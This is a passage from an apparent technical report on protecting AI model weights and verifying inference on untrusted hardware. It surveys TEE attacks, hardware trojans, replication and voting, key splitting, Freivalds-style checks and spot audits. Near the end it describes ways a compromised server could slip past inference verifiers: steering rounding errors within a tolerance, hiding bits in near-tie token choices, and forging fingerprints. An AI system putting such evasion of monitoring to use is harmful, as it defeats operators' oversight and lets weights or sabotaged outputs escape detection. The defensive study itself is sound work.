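AMD issued fixes for Fabricked. Later in 2026, *Mior* broke SEV-SNP through the same interconnect by sending the security processor's memory requests to a device the attacker controls. Like Fabricked, it lets a malicious hypervisor read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. Khandelwal's *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* reports both Mior and *SKYFALL*, an attack that needs control of only the hypervisor and recovers a virtual machine's data from traces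 in the processor's cache.

StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that German researchers disclosed in January 2026, lets an attacker break a protected program's integrity by changing where it looks for its working data. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), the researchers recovered a private encryption key from a single faulty signature. AMD had released microcode updates for most affected server processors in 2025.

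That makes four published software attacks on SEV-SNP in one year. AMD learned of Fabricked in August 2025 and published its advisory in April 2026, so customers can wait months for a warning. The number of attacks doesn't show that Intel's TDX is safer. Schlüter and colleagues concentrated on AMD because it publishes more documentation and source code, while Intel keeps its method of checking the interconnect secret and they found it infeasible to analyse.

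### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Attestation can fail even when the TEE works correctly. A customer usually connects to a server through TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and "attested TLS" adds an attestation report to the connection. The customer needs to know that the report and the encryption keys belong to the same machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that a valid identity and a valid report prove little if they come from different machines.

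*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks that exploit this gap. In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects a connection from the intended server to another machine. In a relay attack, the attacker opens a connection to a genuine TEE, obtains a report, and reuses its contents in a separate connection with the customer. The customer sees a valid report but encrypts data for the attacker, who can read both connections.

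Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented relay attacks, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The affected products include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, which runs AI features on users' messages, and Contrast, from the German company Edgeless Systems. The attack exposes whatever the customer sends, such as a user's prompt or possibly the key to an AI company's model weights.

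*TEE Anchor* gives a less pessimistic assessment of relay attacks. It distinguishes weak methods, which put only a random number in the report, from stronger ones that include the server's certificate. It argues that, under its assumptions, defeating the stronger methods would require physical access to the hardware. This argument depends largely on the attacker being unable to steal a key that the server uses for many connections, an assumption that TEE.fail and DDRop make harder to rely on.

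Researchers have proposed two remedies. *TEE Anchor* would require the server to prove which organisation holds it, so that a genuine report from an unknown machine would no longer be enough. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* ties the report to a key that the server creates for the current connection, and holds back sensitive traffic until the check succeeds. Its prototype runs on confidential virtual machines from the Chinese chipmaker Hygon and needs no changes to existing applications.

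| Attack | Guarantee broken | Access and equipment | Affected products | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Integrity and confidentiality of memory | Access to the motherboard; under €50 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Intel: physical attacks are out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Confidentiality, then attestation | Physical access and control of the operating system; under $1,000 | SGX and TDX on Intel's 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6; SEV-SNP on AMD's Zen 5 | Both makers: out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
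| Fabricked (2026) | Confidentiality, integrity and attestation | Control of the hypervisor and boot firmware; no equipment | SEV-SNP; confirmed on Zen 5 | AMD: firmware updates for Zen 3, 4 and 5 |
| DDRop (2026) | Integrity; on TDX also confidentiality and attestation | One brief visit and control of the host's software; $159 in parts | TDX, server SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Both makers: outside their threat models |
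| Redirected connections (2026) | The link between a report and a connection | Ability to redirect traffic; some versions need a stolen key | Private Processing for WhatsApp, Contrast | A high-severity vulnerability entry; work on a new internet standard |

### The makers' reply

Intel and AMD had both ruled physical attacks out of scope before the interposer attacks appeared. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the research doesn't change the company's earlier out-of-scope statement. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption, so processors already in service will keep the weakness.

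The limit is narrower than many customers would expect. Vaswani and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most TEEs are designed for attackers who can listen to the connection between the processor and its memory, so they encrypt that traffic. De Meulemeester and colleagues describe confidential computing as a way to protect data even from the cloud provider, and the provider physically possesses every server. Whether the makers' reply is good enough depends on who owns the building and who has handled the machine.

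The reply is reasonable for a data centre rented from a reputable company. Chuang and colleagues accept that makers designed server TEEs for places where the operator provides physical security. The TEE protects the customer from the operator's software and remote staff, but the customer relies on the operator's guards and access records for protection against physical attacks. Technicians and contractors who can open the racks remain a threat, as do authorities who can compel the operator to let them in. An attacker using DDRop needs only one short visit and can do everything afterwards through software.

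The reply offers no defense if the machine's owner is hostile. An owner controls the hypervisor and boot firmware, and can attach an interposer without having to hurry or evade guards. Chuang and colleagues found real systems that depend on TEEs in this situation. BuilderNet, which is part of the Ethereum blockchain ecosystem and handles millions of dollars a month, uses TDX so that participants don't have to trust its server operators. The researchers showed that an operator could extract its secrets and profit from other people's transactions without detection. An AI company that installed its model on a customer's servers would face the same problem if the customer wanted the weights.

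The makers' reply applies least well to a component altered in shipping, because the customer and the operator may both be honest, and the operator's guards can't stop tampering that happened before delivery. De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that an attacker could plant an interposer or swap in a modified memory module during transit. The TEE.fail equipment would be hard to hide because it includes a laboratory instrument, but the DDRop equipment is a small board. A hidden board is useless until the attacker also controls the host's software, so a well-defended hypervisor still helps. The operator can also inspect memory modules on arrival and use tamper detection afterwards.

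Attestation gives no protection against a chip altered before it leaves the factory. Vaswani and colleagues went further than most by assuming that attackers control manufacturing and assembly after the design is complete, and they devised ways to load firmware and create each chip's identity safely despite this. But they still trust the finished chip to behave as designed. With a genuine key and genuine firmware, an accelerator containing the trojan that Warnecke and colleagues built would pass every attestation check while giving wrong answers.

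### Which attackers a TEE still stops

A TEE is most useful against someone who breaks into the host remotely. Without one, a customer who escapes from a neighbouring virtual machine, or an intruder who takes over the host's operating system, can copy the weights from memory with ordinary tools. If a TEE protects the weights, the attacker also needs an unpatched flaw in the TEE, control of the boot firmware, or an accomplice who can reach the server. An administrator without access to the racks faces similar obstacles. For an AI company with valuable weights, this protection is probably worth losing a few percent of throughput.

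A TEE only delays the most capable attackers. A state that can compel a data centre operator or intercept a delivery can get the physical access that TEE makers exclude from their threat models, and it has the resources to look for software flaws like those behind Fabricked and Mior. A TEE also doesn't stop an attacker who is already inside the protected virtual machine, or prevent the serving software from leaking weights through its answers to users.

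The customer can set stricter conditions for releasing keys than the standard check does. Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to a list of individual processors known to be in secure places, or at least requiring proof that a server is in a particular cloud. A report forged with a key stolen from another machine would then fail, even though its signature was valid. An interposer in an approved server would still succeed, so the protection depends on how secure the buildings and hardware deliveries are.

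Releasing a key is also hard to undo. AMD can repair a flaw in its firmware, and a customer can stop trusting a compromised processor, but neither step recovers weights that someone has already copied. An AI company that considers a server's owner hostile should therefore not send the key to that server, even if the attestation report is valid.

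## Spreading work over independent hardware

Running the same computation on several machines and comparing the results can catch an accelerator trojan that attestation misses. The comparison won't reveal the trojan if the other machines have it too.

### How many machines are enough

Suppose that at most f machines in a group are bad and the bad ones may cooperate. The number of machines needed depends on the goal.

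| Goal | Machines needed | If one may be bad | Other trusted parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a wrong result | f+1 | 2 | The part that compares results |
| Outvote a wrong result | 2f+1 | 3 | The voter |
| Reach agreement without a voter or signatures | 3f+1 | 4 | None |

If at most f machines are faulty, any group of f+1 includes at least one honest machine. If all f+1 results match, they match the honest machine's result and must be right. If they differ, at least one machine is faulty, but the comparison doesn't show which. With 2f+1 machines, the honest ones outnumber the faulty ones, so a trusted voter can pick the majority's answer.

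Without a trusted voter, the machines have to exchange results, and a bad machine can send different values to different recipients. Suppose machine A sends 42 to B and 17 to C, and B then tells C that it received 42. C can't tell whether A sent conflicting values or B misreported what it received. A fourth machine solves this by giving C another report to compare. Digital signatures also help, because B could forward A's signed message and C would see that A had signed two different values.

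In *The Path to Fault- and Intrusion-Resilient Manycore Systems on a Chip*, Shoker, Esteves-Verissimo and Völp (2023) point out that a small trusted circuit in each machine can reduce the number of machines needed to tolerate f faulty ones from 3f+1 to 2f+1. One such circuit, called USIG, is little more than a counter and a secret key. It gives each outgoing message its own number and an authentication code, so a machine can't send two versions of the same message. But a single flipped bit in the counter could be catastrophic for the agreement, so the circuit needs error correction, which makes it more complex.

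#### Three accelerators and a 1% risk

Suppose an operator has three accelerators and a trusted voter, and each accelerator has a 1% chance of being compromised. An attacker who compromises two or three of them controls the vote. If the compromises are independent and each has probability q, the chance of a bad majority is 3q²(1−q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³. For q = 0.01, this is about 0.03%, roughly 34 times lower than the risk with one accelerator.

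If one supplier's flaw accounts for each accelerator's entire 1% risk and affects all three, the chance of a bad majority is still 1%, so the two extra machines don't reduce it. If a shared flaw accounts for only 0.1 percentage points of that 1%, the chance is about 0.12%, still four times the figure for independent accelerators.

The operator could instead require all three results to match. An attacker would then need to compromise all three accelerators to get a wrong answer accepted. If the compromises are independent, the chance of this is one in a million. But a single compromised accelerator could stop the service, and the chance of having at least one is about 3%.

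Voters also differ in what they do when all three results disagree. *Diversity for Microelectronics Lifecycle Security* (Hamlet, Mayo and colleagues, 2018), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, compares several types. A voter that compares whole results can refuse to answer, which favours integrity. A voter that takes the majority for each bit separately always produces an answer, which favours availability, but that answer may match none of the three results.

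### Voting on every memory access

In *SAFER PATH*, Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby used voting to build a computer from processors they didn't trust. They worked for Australia's defence research organisation, and the Australian military has to buy commercial chips that nobody can guarantee are free of trojans. Their design places a small trusted circuit between the processors and the memory. Three processors run the same program in step, and the circuit votes on every read and write, so a trojan in one processor can't fetch extra data or store a wrong result.

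A processor could still leak its data through a side channel such as its power use. To limit such leaks, the program moves from one group of three processors to another as it runs, so each processor handles only fragments of the data.

The 2012 prototype had 30 Leon3 processors on one FPGA, arranged in ten groups of three. The trusted circuit needed 1,096 lookup tables, less than half as many as a single Leon3. Voting alone didn't reduce throughput. To test fragmentation, the researchers ran the part of the AES encryption algorithm that expands a 128-bit key, and switched groups after every 32 bits of output. No processor had access to more than 32 bits at a time, but the program ran about 2.3 times slower.

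When the researchers made one processor in a group issue a wrong request, the program continued correctly, but when they altered two processors in the same way, the wrong request went through. The 30 processors were identical, so a trojan in the Leon3 design would have been in all of them. The prototype therefore tested the voting but not the hardware diversity that the approach relies on.

Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby's next design, described in *Hardware Trojan Resistant Computation using Heterogeneous COTS Processors* (2013), used 12 processors of three unrelated architectures, arranged in four groups with one of each. These processors can't run in step because they take different amounts of time over the same task. Each one therefore posts its requests in a "message box", and the trusted circuit acts once all three in the active group have posted the same request.

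A program that finds prime numbers below 5,000 took 1,436 seconds on this system, compared with 732 seconds on the slowest processor alone. The message boxes caused the extra delay, and each group could run only as fast as its slowest member. The prototype halted unless votes were unanimous, so a single bad processor could stop it. All 12 processors were on the same FPGA, so a trojan in that chip could have affected all of them. Separate chips would avoid this problem, and Beaumont and colleagues say their design would work with separate chips.

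### Myst: splitting a key between suppliers

Voting protects integrity, but it requires several processors to handle the same data. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) criticises both designs on the grounds that simple replication doesn't protect confidentiality. This criticism doesn't account for fragmentation, but any of the three processors in a group could leak whatever the group is handling.

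Their own system, Myst, protects cryptographic keys by giving each chip only part of the key. It uses a type of encryption based on points on an elliptic curve, which can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. Multiplying a public point G by a secret number is easy, but working out the secret number from the result is infeasible. With three chips, Myst works as follows:

1. Each chip picks a random secret number, x₁, x₂ or x₃, and multiplies G by it to get a public value, Y₁, Y₂ or Y₃.
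2. The chips exchange hashes of their public values, and then the values themselves. Committing to a hash first stops a malicious chip from waiting for the other values and choosing its own so that the combined key is one it knows.
3. The public key is Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃. The matching private key is x₁ + x₂ + x₃, but no chip ever calculates this sum.
4. An encrypted message has two parts, C₁ and C₂. To decrypt it, each chip multiplies C₁ by its own secret number and returns the negative of the result. The user's computer adds the three results to C₂, which gives the original message.

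The prototype is a circuit board with 120 smart-card chips in groups of three, each chip in a group from a different manufacturer. Using all 40 groups, it performed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures per second. A single decryption took about 119 milliseconds and a signature about 517. Using three chips instead of one added less than 1% to these times because the chips work in parallel. Generating a key took about 300 milliseconds longer than on one chip because the chips have to exchange messages.

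A key stays secret if at least one of the three chips is honest, or if all three are malicious but don't all collude. This is a weaker assumption than voting requires, since two colluding processors can outvote the third. However, the chips must come from separate supply chains. If one company designs all three and only the factories differ, Myst protects against a malicious factory but not a malicious designer.

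This configuration doesn't protect availability, because any chip can block an operation by not taking part. One malicious manufacturer could stop all 40 groups, since each contains one of its chips. Mavroudis and colleagues accept this risk because a chip that stops working is easier to spot and replace than one that leaks keys. If any two of the three chips could complete an operation, the group would keep working when one stopped, but two colluding chips could steal the key.

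Myst is also secure only if the software on the cards and the operator who sets them up are trustworthy. An attacker who takes over an authorised computer can use Myst to decrypt or sign things, but can't extract the key.

According to *A witch-hunt for trojans in our chips*, a Bentham's Gaze blog post about Myst, nobody had publicly confirmed a trojan in the circuitry of a commercial or military chip when Myst appeared. But the design also protects against accidental flaws. Mavroudis and colleagues cite a study in which researchers broke 184 public keys used by Taiwanese citizens because some smart cards had faulty random-number generators. In Myst, one working generator in a group is enough to make the combined key unpredictable.

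### Scrambling the input so that a trojan never activates

Duplication is meant to limit the effect of a trojan that activates. Adam Waksman and Simha Sethumadhavan, computer scientists at Columbia University, tried to prevent activation instead. *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources* (Waksman, 2014) describes extra circuits that scramble the data going into each part of a chip. A trojan needs a rare trigger, because testers would notice one that activated often. Scrambling makes it very unlikely that the trigger reaches the trojan in a form that activates it.

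The simplest trigger is a particular value in the data. If part of a chip only stores or moves data, the defender can add a circuit that combines the data with a random number on the way in and reverses this on the way out. Parts that calculate need a scrambling method that still allows the correct result to be recovered. For example, if a circuit squares numbers, the defender can multiply the input x by a random number y. The circuit then computes (xy)², which the defender divides by y² to get x². If the trigger is 64 bits long, the chance of a scrambled value matching it is negligible.

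Other trojans activate on a sequence of values. Reordering the inputs or inserting harmless extra ones breaks up the sequence. A third kind activates after a set time. The defence is to reset each part of the chip at intervals shorter than the longest test that part has passed. The trojan's counter then either reaches its target during testing, when people can notice the effect, or never reaches it.

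Resets would also stop the counting trojan that Ahmed and colleagues inserted through a compiler, even with its counter set to a million. If testers run the circuit for 10,000 inferences without a reset, and the operator resets it at least once every 10,000 inferences, the counter can't reach a million.

Waksman and Sethumadhavan built a small microcontroller with these protections, which added less than 8% to its area. They couldn't find a suitable way to scramble the inputs to its adder, so they used two adders and compared the results.

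The method misses several kinds of trigger. Scrambling digital data does not stop a trojan triggered by temperature or another physical condition, or one that activates at random. A counter in non-volatile memory survives a reset. A trojan that is always active needs no trigger, so defenders depend on testing to find it. The factory could also omit or bypass the scrambling circuits, since it makes the chip after the designers have added them. A trojan could try to work out the random numbers and undo the scrambling, but the circuit the researchers built to do this was so large that they expected designers to notice it.

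### Sandia's tests of altered circuits

If suitable chips from different suppliers aren't available, a designer can try to create diversity by altering one design. Hamlet and colleagues tested this on 21 versions of an AES encryption circuit, each containing a known trojan. They used a neural network to pick out suspicious parts of the circuit and changed those parts at random, keeping each change only if the circuit still encrypted a set of test messages correctly.

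The changes disabled 17 of the 21 trojans. Two others, designed to drain a device's battery, were altered but would probably still have worked. The last two were unaffected.

The altered circuits sometimes produced errors of their own. A circuit whose changes had been checked against 2,000 test messages failed an average of 330 out of 100,000 further tests. Combining three altered versions by majority vote reduced the average to 19. With 10,000 test messages, the average was 98 for one circuit and four with voting.

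These results support random changes as a way to disable trojans, but they don't show that voting can defeat them. The voting corrected errors that the changes had introduced. It was also less effective than it would have been if the versions' errors were independent. At a failure rate of 330 in 100,000, the formula 3q² − 2q³ predicts about three failures after voting, but the actual figure was 19. Part of the gap may be because some circuits were much less reliable than average. But Hamlet and colleagues also found that an input that caused an error in one version was more likely to cause errors in the others.

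They also identify two limits of diversity in voting systems. If the original design contains a trojan and every version reproduces that design's outputs, the versions all give the same wrong outputs and the voter accepts them. Voting also doesn't stop leaks through power use, because the versions' power signals add together.

### What this means for large models

Running three copies of a large model takes three times as many accelerators and about three times as much electricity as running one. Few companies supply suitable accelerators, and competing products may come from the same factory or contain memory from the same manufacturer. Running every copy on the same type of accelerator gives little protection against a trojan in its design. If the operator uses different types, they may have to adapt and maintain the serving software for each, and they can't require identical results because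 even uncompromised machines differ slightly in their arithmetic.

Duplication improves integrity but weakens confidentiality, because each machine holds a copy of the weights and an attacker needs to compromise only one to steal them. In the earlier example, voting among three machines reduced the chance of a bad majority from 1% to 0.03%, but the chance that at least one machine is compromised is about 3%.

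Splitting the weights between suppliers, as Myst does with keys, is harder. Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication, which can be split into sums. Two accelerators could each hold a random-looking share of the weights, and a trusted machine could add their results. But the calculations between the multiplications can't be split this way, so the trusted machine would have to combine the results and do those calculations itself at every layer. For a large model, the traffic between the machines would probably make this too slow for ordinary use.

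Duplication is more practical for small components that protect the model, and the best candidate is the key that decrypts the weights. A key server needs this key only when an inference server starts, so the 119 milliseconds that Myst takes wouldn't matter. With three chips from different suppliers, attackers would have to compromise all three and work together to extract the key from them. The protection ends when the inference server decrypts the weights, because a compromised accelerator there can read them.

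A gateway, the machine that all outgoing traffic passes through, is also suitable because it handles text, which takes far less computing power to check than to generate. Three small computers with different processors could apply the same rules to each message, and a trusted circuit could release the message only if all three produced identical copies. Beaumont and colleagues ran a remote-desktop program on three different processors in a similar way. Their trusted circuit for three processors needed only 125 lookup tables, about 5% as many as a Leon3 processor. Requiring unanimity makes sense because blocking a legitimate message usually does less harm than releasing stolen weights. A mistake in the rules would still affect all three computers, and an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that even separately written programs can contain the same mistakes.

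Duplicating the verifier, which checks the inference server's work, takes little extra computation if it checks only a sample of the answers. If each verifier reruns 1% of the answers, and each rerun takes as much computation as the original, three verifiers would add about 3% to the service's computation, while two more copies of the whole service would add 200%. Each verifier that reruns the model needs the weights, so it gives an attacker another place to steal them. But a verifier only has to report whether an answer passed, so the operator can restrict its outgoing connection much more tightly than that of a server that sends text to users.

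## Checking a model's computation on a machine that is not trusted

A verifier that reran every answer would roughly double the arithmetic the service requires. But matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a neural network, takes far less arithmetic to check than to perform.

### Freivalds' test

The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for matrix products in 1977. An untrusted machine receives two matrices, A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and returns a matrix C that should equal AB. The verifier then takes three steps:

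1. It draws a random vector r with n entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. It multiplies C by r and accepts C if Cr equals A(Br).

To check whether a matrix C returned by the machine equals AB, the verifier picks a random vector r of 0s and 1s and tests whether A(Br) = Cr. A correct C always passes, because A(Br) = (AB)r, but a wrong C can pass by chance. For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the machine returns 51 in place of 50. The error is in the second column, so the test detects it only if the second entry of r is 1, which is true of two of the four possible vectors.

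A single check with a random vector r of 0s and 1s misses an error in a claimed matrix product C = AB with a probability of at most one half. Let D = C − AB. If C is wrong, D has some nonzero entry d, in row i and column j. C passes only if every entry of Dr is zero. Entry i of Dr equals d·rⱼ plus a sum s that depends only on the other entries of r, so it is s if rⱼ is 0 and s + d if rⱼ is 1. These can't both be zero because d isn't zero, so at least one of the two equally likely values of rⱼ exposes the error. With k independent draws of r, a wrong C passes with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a million for 20 draws.

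Multiplying the matrices by the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications. The test multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes 3n². For n = 4,096, one draw takes about 1/1,365 as many multiplications as the full product, and 20 draws take about 1.5% as many. Choosing the entries of r from a larger set of numbers takes less computation than repeating the test. At most one value of rⱼ can let the error go undetected, so a single draw with a million possible values per entry is about as reliable as 20 binary draws.

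The saving in time is smaller than the saving in arithmetic. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports timings of ten draws on three kinds of chip. The overhead fell in proportion to the matrix size, but faster chips needed larger matrices before the test was worthwhile, because memory speed limits how fast a matrix can be multiplied by a few vectors. Running the ten draws as one batch made the test six to seven times faster on an H100.

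The machine must also commit to C before it can learn r. Otherwise it could choose a wrong C whose errors cancel out for that r. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a design in which the verifier freezes the claimed product before drawing its secret vectors.

A verifier that holds the genuine weights would almost certainly catch the accelerator trojan that Warnecke and colleagues built, because the chip returns a product computed with the wrong weights. The test depends only on the result, so it would almost certainly also catch the altered arithmetic library in GPUBreach and accidental faults in a multiplication.

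### Slalom: a TEE that checks a GPU

Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, used the test to speed up neural networks protected by a TEE. The TEE hands the matrix products to a fast, untrusted GPU in the same machine and does the rest itself. In the image classifier VGG16, the rest is only about 1.5% of the computation. The version that also hides the user's data from the GPU works as follows:

1. The TEE rounds the weights and inputs to integers and does all arithmetic modulo a prime number slightly below 2²⁴, so that results are exact.
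2. Before a request arrives, the TEE draws a random mask r for each layer and computes rW, the product of the mask and the layer's weights W.
3. During the request, it adds the mask to the layer's input x and sends x + r to the GPU, which sees only random-looking numbers.
4. The GPU returns (x + r)W. The TEE subtracts rW, which leaves xW.
5. The TEE checks xW with Freivalds' test, applies the layer's non-linear function and moves on to the next layer.

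The trusted execution environment (TEE) can prepare most of the test in advance because the weights W don't change between requests. It draws a secret random vector s and stores Ws. To check a claimed result y for an input x, it compares y·s with x·(Ws), which takes one multiplication for each entry of the input and output. With two secret vectors, whose entries were drawn from about a million values, a wrong result from a 50-layer network had less than a 1 in 22 billion chance of passing.

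The stored vector s must stay secret, because an attacker who learned it could add any error e for which e·s = 0 and still pass the check. Attacks such as TEE.fail, which read secrets out of a TEE, would therefore break Slalom's integrity as well as its confidentiality. Reusing s also gradually weakens the guarantee. Tramèr and Boneh show that the chance of missing an error grows at most in proportion to the number of checks, so a billion checks at 2⁻⁴⁰ each could raise it to about one in a thousand. A busy server would need to replace s from time to time.

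The tests used a desktop Intel processor with SGX and an NVIDIA Titan XP. Using the GPU and checking its work increased VGG16's throughput by up to 20.3 times compared with running everything in the TEE, or up to 10.7 times with masking. MobileNet, which is designed to do little arithmetic per layer, gained only 3.6 to 6.4 times without masking. Rounding to integers reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

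An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times faster than the TEE, so Slalom reached at most about 40% of the unprotected GPU's speed. The TEE and GPU had to exchange data after every layer, which came to more than 50 MB per image for VGG16. Masking was slow because the TEE had to load a stored product for every layer, and each mask could be used only once. Preparing a mask takes a full multiplication inside the TEE, so the TEE still does this work, only earlier. The TEE also had only 128 MB of protected memory and ran on one thread, limits that later server TEEs have largely removed.

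Slalom doesn't hide the weights from the GPU. It also doesn't suit training, because every step changes the weights and makes the stored products useless.

### Checking one token at a time

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a single user, each step multiplies a weight matrix M by one vector x. Freivalds' test then saves no computation, because combining the rows of M with a random vector takes as much work as computing Mx.

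A verifier that waits for the finished answer can avoid the problem by stacking the vectors for all the tokens into one matrix. Waiting also makes a plain rerun more efficient because, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, a model typically processes known text at three to ten times the throughput it reaches when generating that text.

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to check even a single product with little computation. The user's computer starts from a random vector with only a few nonzero entries, so it needs only a few rows of M. On its own, this test would miss a single altered output unless the computer happened to pick the corresponding row. The method therefore applies an error-correcting code to the outputs, which spreads any error over many entries of a longer vector. If a code spread every error over at least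 10% of the entries, the probability that 200 randomly chosen entries would all miss it would be at most 0.9²⁰⁰, which is less than one in a billion.

The check also needs an encoded copy of the weights. Anyone can prepare this copy in advance and confirm that it is correct, because the code and the weights are public. Unlike Slalom, the method stores no secret that an attacker could steal.

In Maverick, the server does the multiplications and the user's computer does everything else, including attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. With Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, a laptop without a separate GPU and a desktop with a small one generated verified text 81 to 270 times faster than they could alone. Neither could run a 400-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 4 alone, but with the server's help the laptop reached 7 to 15 tokens per second and the desktop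 24 to 33. These tests used a 1 Gb/s network. A slow home connection would probably reduce the speed, because the server sends the results of the multiplications over the network.

In this mode the server sees the prompt. A second mode hides it with masks but needs a round trip for every multiplication, so it suits machines in the same data centre. Both modes assume public weights. A company with secret weights could still use the method internally, with a small trusted machine in place of the user's computer.

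### Spot checks

An operator can also check only a random share of the answers. If the operator checks each answer with probability q, all of m altered answers go undetected with probability (1 − q)ᵐ, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

When the audit rate q is 1% and an attacker alters m = 300 answers, the chance of catching at least one is 95%. An attacker has to alter about 3/q answers before the chance reaches 95%, so auditing 10% of answers brings the number down to about 29. These audits work well against large-scale sabotage, such as a provider routinely substituting a cheaper model, but at a 1% audit rate an average of 99 altered answers get out before the first is caught.

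A small random audit will almost always miss a single alteration, even a decisive one. If a compromised coding assistant inserts one security flaw into one company's software, a 1% audit misses it 99% of the time. Catching it with 95% probability requires auditing 95% of answers. Hardware trojans with rare triggers are hard to catch for the same reason, since only the answers that contain the trigger count towards m. Merbaum and colleagues' code avoids this weakness within a single multiplication by turning one error into many, but no similar method can spread an altered answer across a server's other answers.

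The formula also assumes that the server can't predict which answers the verifier will audit. The server should therefore commit to its answers, for example by sending their hashes to the verifier, before the verifier randomly chooses which ones to audit. An operator who knows which answers matter most can audit them at a higher rate and withhold them until the audit finishes. In ordinary chat, the audit usually comes after the user has read the answer.

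### Why honest machines disagree

An audit is useful only if the verifier can tell a wrong answer from a right one. Comparing the text from two machines is not enough, because two machines that run the same model correctly can still produce different text.

The main cause is floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each addition. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218.

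Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of many terms, often thousands. A GPU divides the sum among many threads and then combines the parts. How it divides the sum depends on the GPU model and on the kernel (here, a small program that runs on the GPU, not an operating system's kernel). It can also depend on the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. The same prompt may therefore produce slightly different numbers on the same machine at busy and quiet times. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) notes that even the arrangement of the data in memory can change the order of addition.

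These differences are tiny, but text generation can amplify them. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that one changed token alters every token after it. A verifier can prevent this by feeding the server's own text into its copy of the model. At each position, it computes the scores for the next token and checks whether the server's choice fits them. If the server picks tokens at random in proportion to their scores, the verifier also needs the random seed, and the method becomes the fixed-seed replay used to detect stolen weights.

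### What fits inside a tolerance

Rounding differs between honest machines, so a verifier of floating-point work has to accept small mismatches. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes the two options for Freivalds' test. The verifier can require exact equality if the machine works with integers modulo a prime, as in Slalom, or accept any difference below a small tolerance if the machine works in floating point.

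VeriAttn, the system in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026), leaves attention on the GPU, including a step that produces floating-point results, so it uses a tolerance. A TEE checks the multiplications with a version of Freivalds' test that draws its random numbers from a normal distribution. Its developers set the tolerance by measuring honest GPU runs. If the GPU used for those measurements were already compromised, the tolerance could be too wide.

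Adding a tolerance to Freivalds' test makes its bound depend on the size of the error. *Kernel Contracts* reports that detection falls into three regions. This is expected, because the check misses errors well below the tolerance, catches those well above it, and catches those in between only on some random draws.

One way an attacker can exploit the check's tolerance for rounding errors is to push the errors in a chosen direction. Ordinary rounding errors partly cancel, so over 64 layers they might add up to about eight times the error of one layer. Deliberate errors in the same direction could add up to 64 times the error of one layer if later layers passed them on unchanged. Checking the final scores as well as each layer would limit this.

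An attacker can also exploit near ties between tokens. If two tokens have almost the same score, an honest machine might have produced either, so the verifier has to accept both. If one token in a hundred is such a tie, an attacker could hide about ten bits in a 1,000-token answer by choosing between them. The replay method in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* left less than 0.5% of the traffic from a 30-billion-parameter model usable for hidden data. The attacker's choice also affects integrity when a tie determines the outcome, for instance if a model is evenly balanced between approving and rejecting a loan.

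Some methods compare compact fingerprints of the model's intermediate values instead of its choice of tokens. These methods tolerate rounding well but leave a larger gap, because a matching fingerprint shows that the model processed the text, not that it chose the text. The same paper points out that a malicious server could write any text, run it through the genuine model afterwards, and send a matching fingerprint.

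### The cost of identical bits

Operators can remove the tolerance by making every machine add numbers in the same order. RepOps, a software library that Arun and colleagues built for this purpose, computes the entries of a matrix product in parallel but adds the terms of each entry in a fixed order.

On large matrices, this took about 35% longer than NVIDIA's standard library on a T4 GPU and 60% to 70% longer on an RTX 3090. The overhead was higher for small matrices, at around 200% for a size of 256. Answering requests with a one-billion-parameter Llama model took 58% longer on an A100 but 218% longer on the T4, which has less memory. The overhead was 98% for an eight-billion-parameter model on a larger A100.

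These comparisons understate the overhead for a modern service. RepOps supported only 32-bit arithmetic, while most services use 16 bits or fewer, which is faster. It also worked on only one GPU at a time, and large models need many.

Integer arithmetic is another way to get identical results, because adding integers in a different order never changes the total, but it reduces accuracy. Solberg converted all of Qwen2.5-32B to integer arithmetic, and the converted model's top-ranked token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. On two Qwen3 models, scores on standard tests of knowledge and school mathematics stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. Maverick loses much less accuracy because it returns to floating point between multiplications. On a standard text, its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) differed from the original's by at most 0.2%.

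### Disputes that come down to one operation

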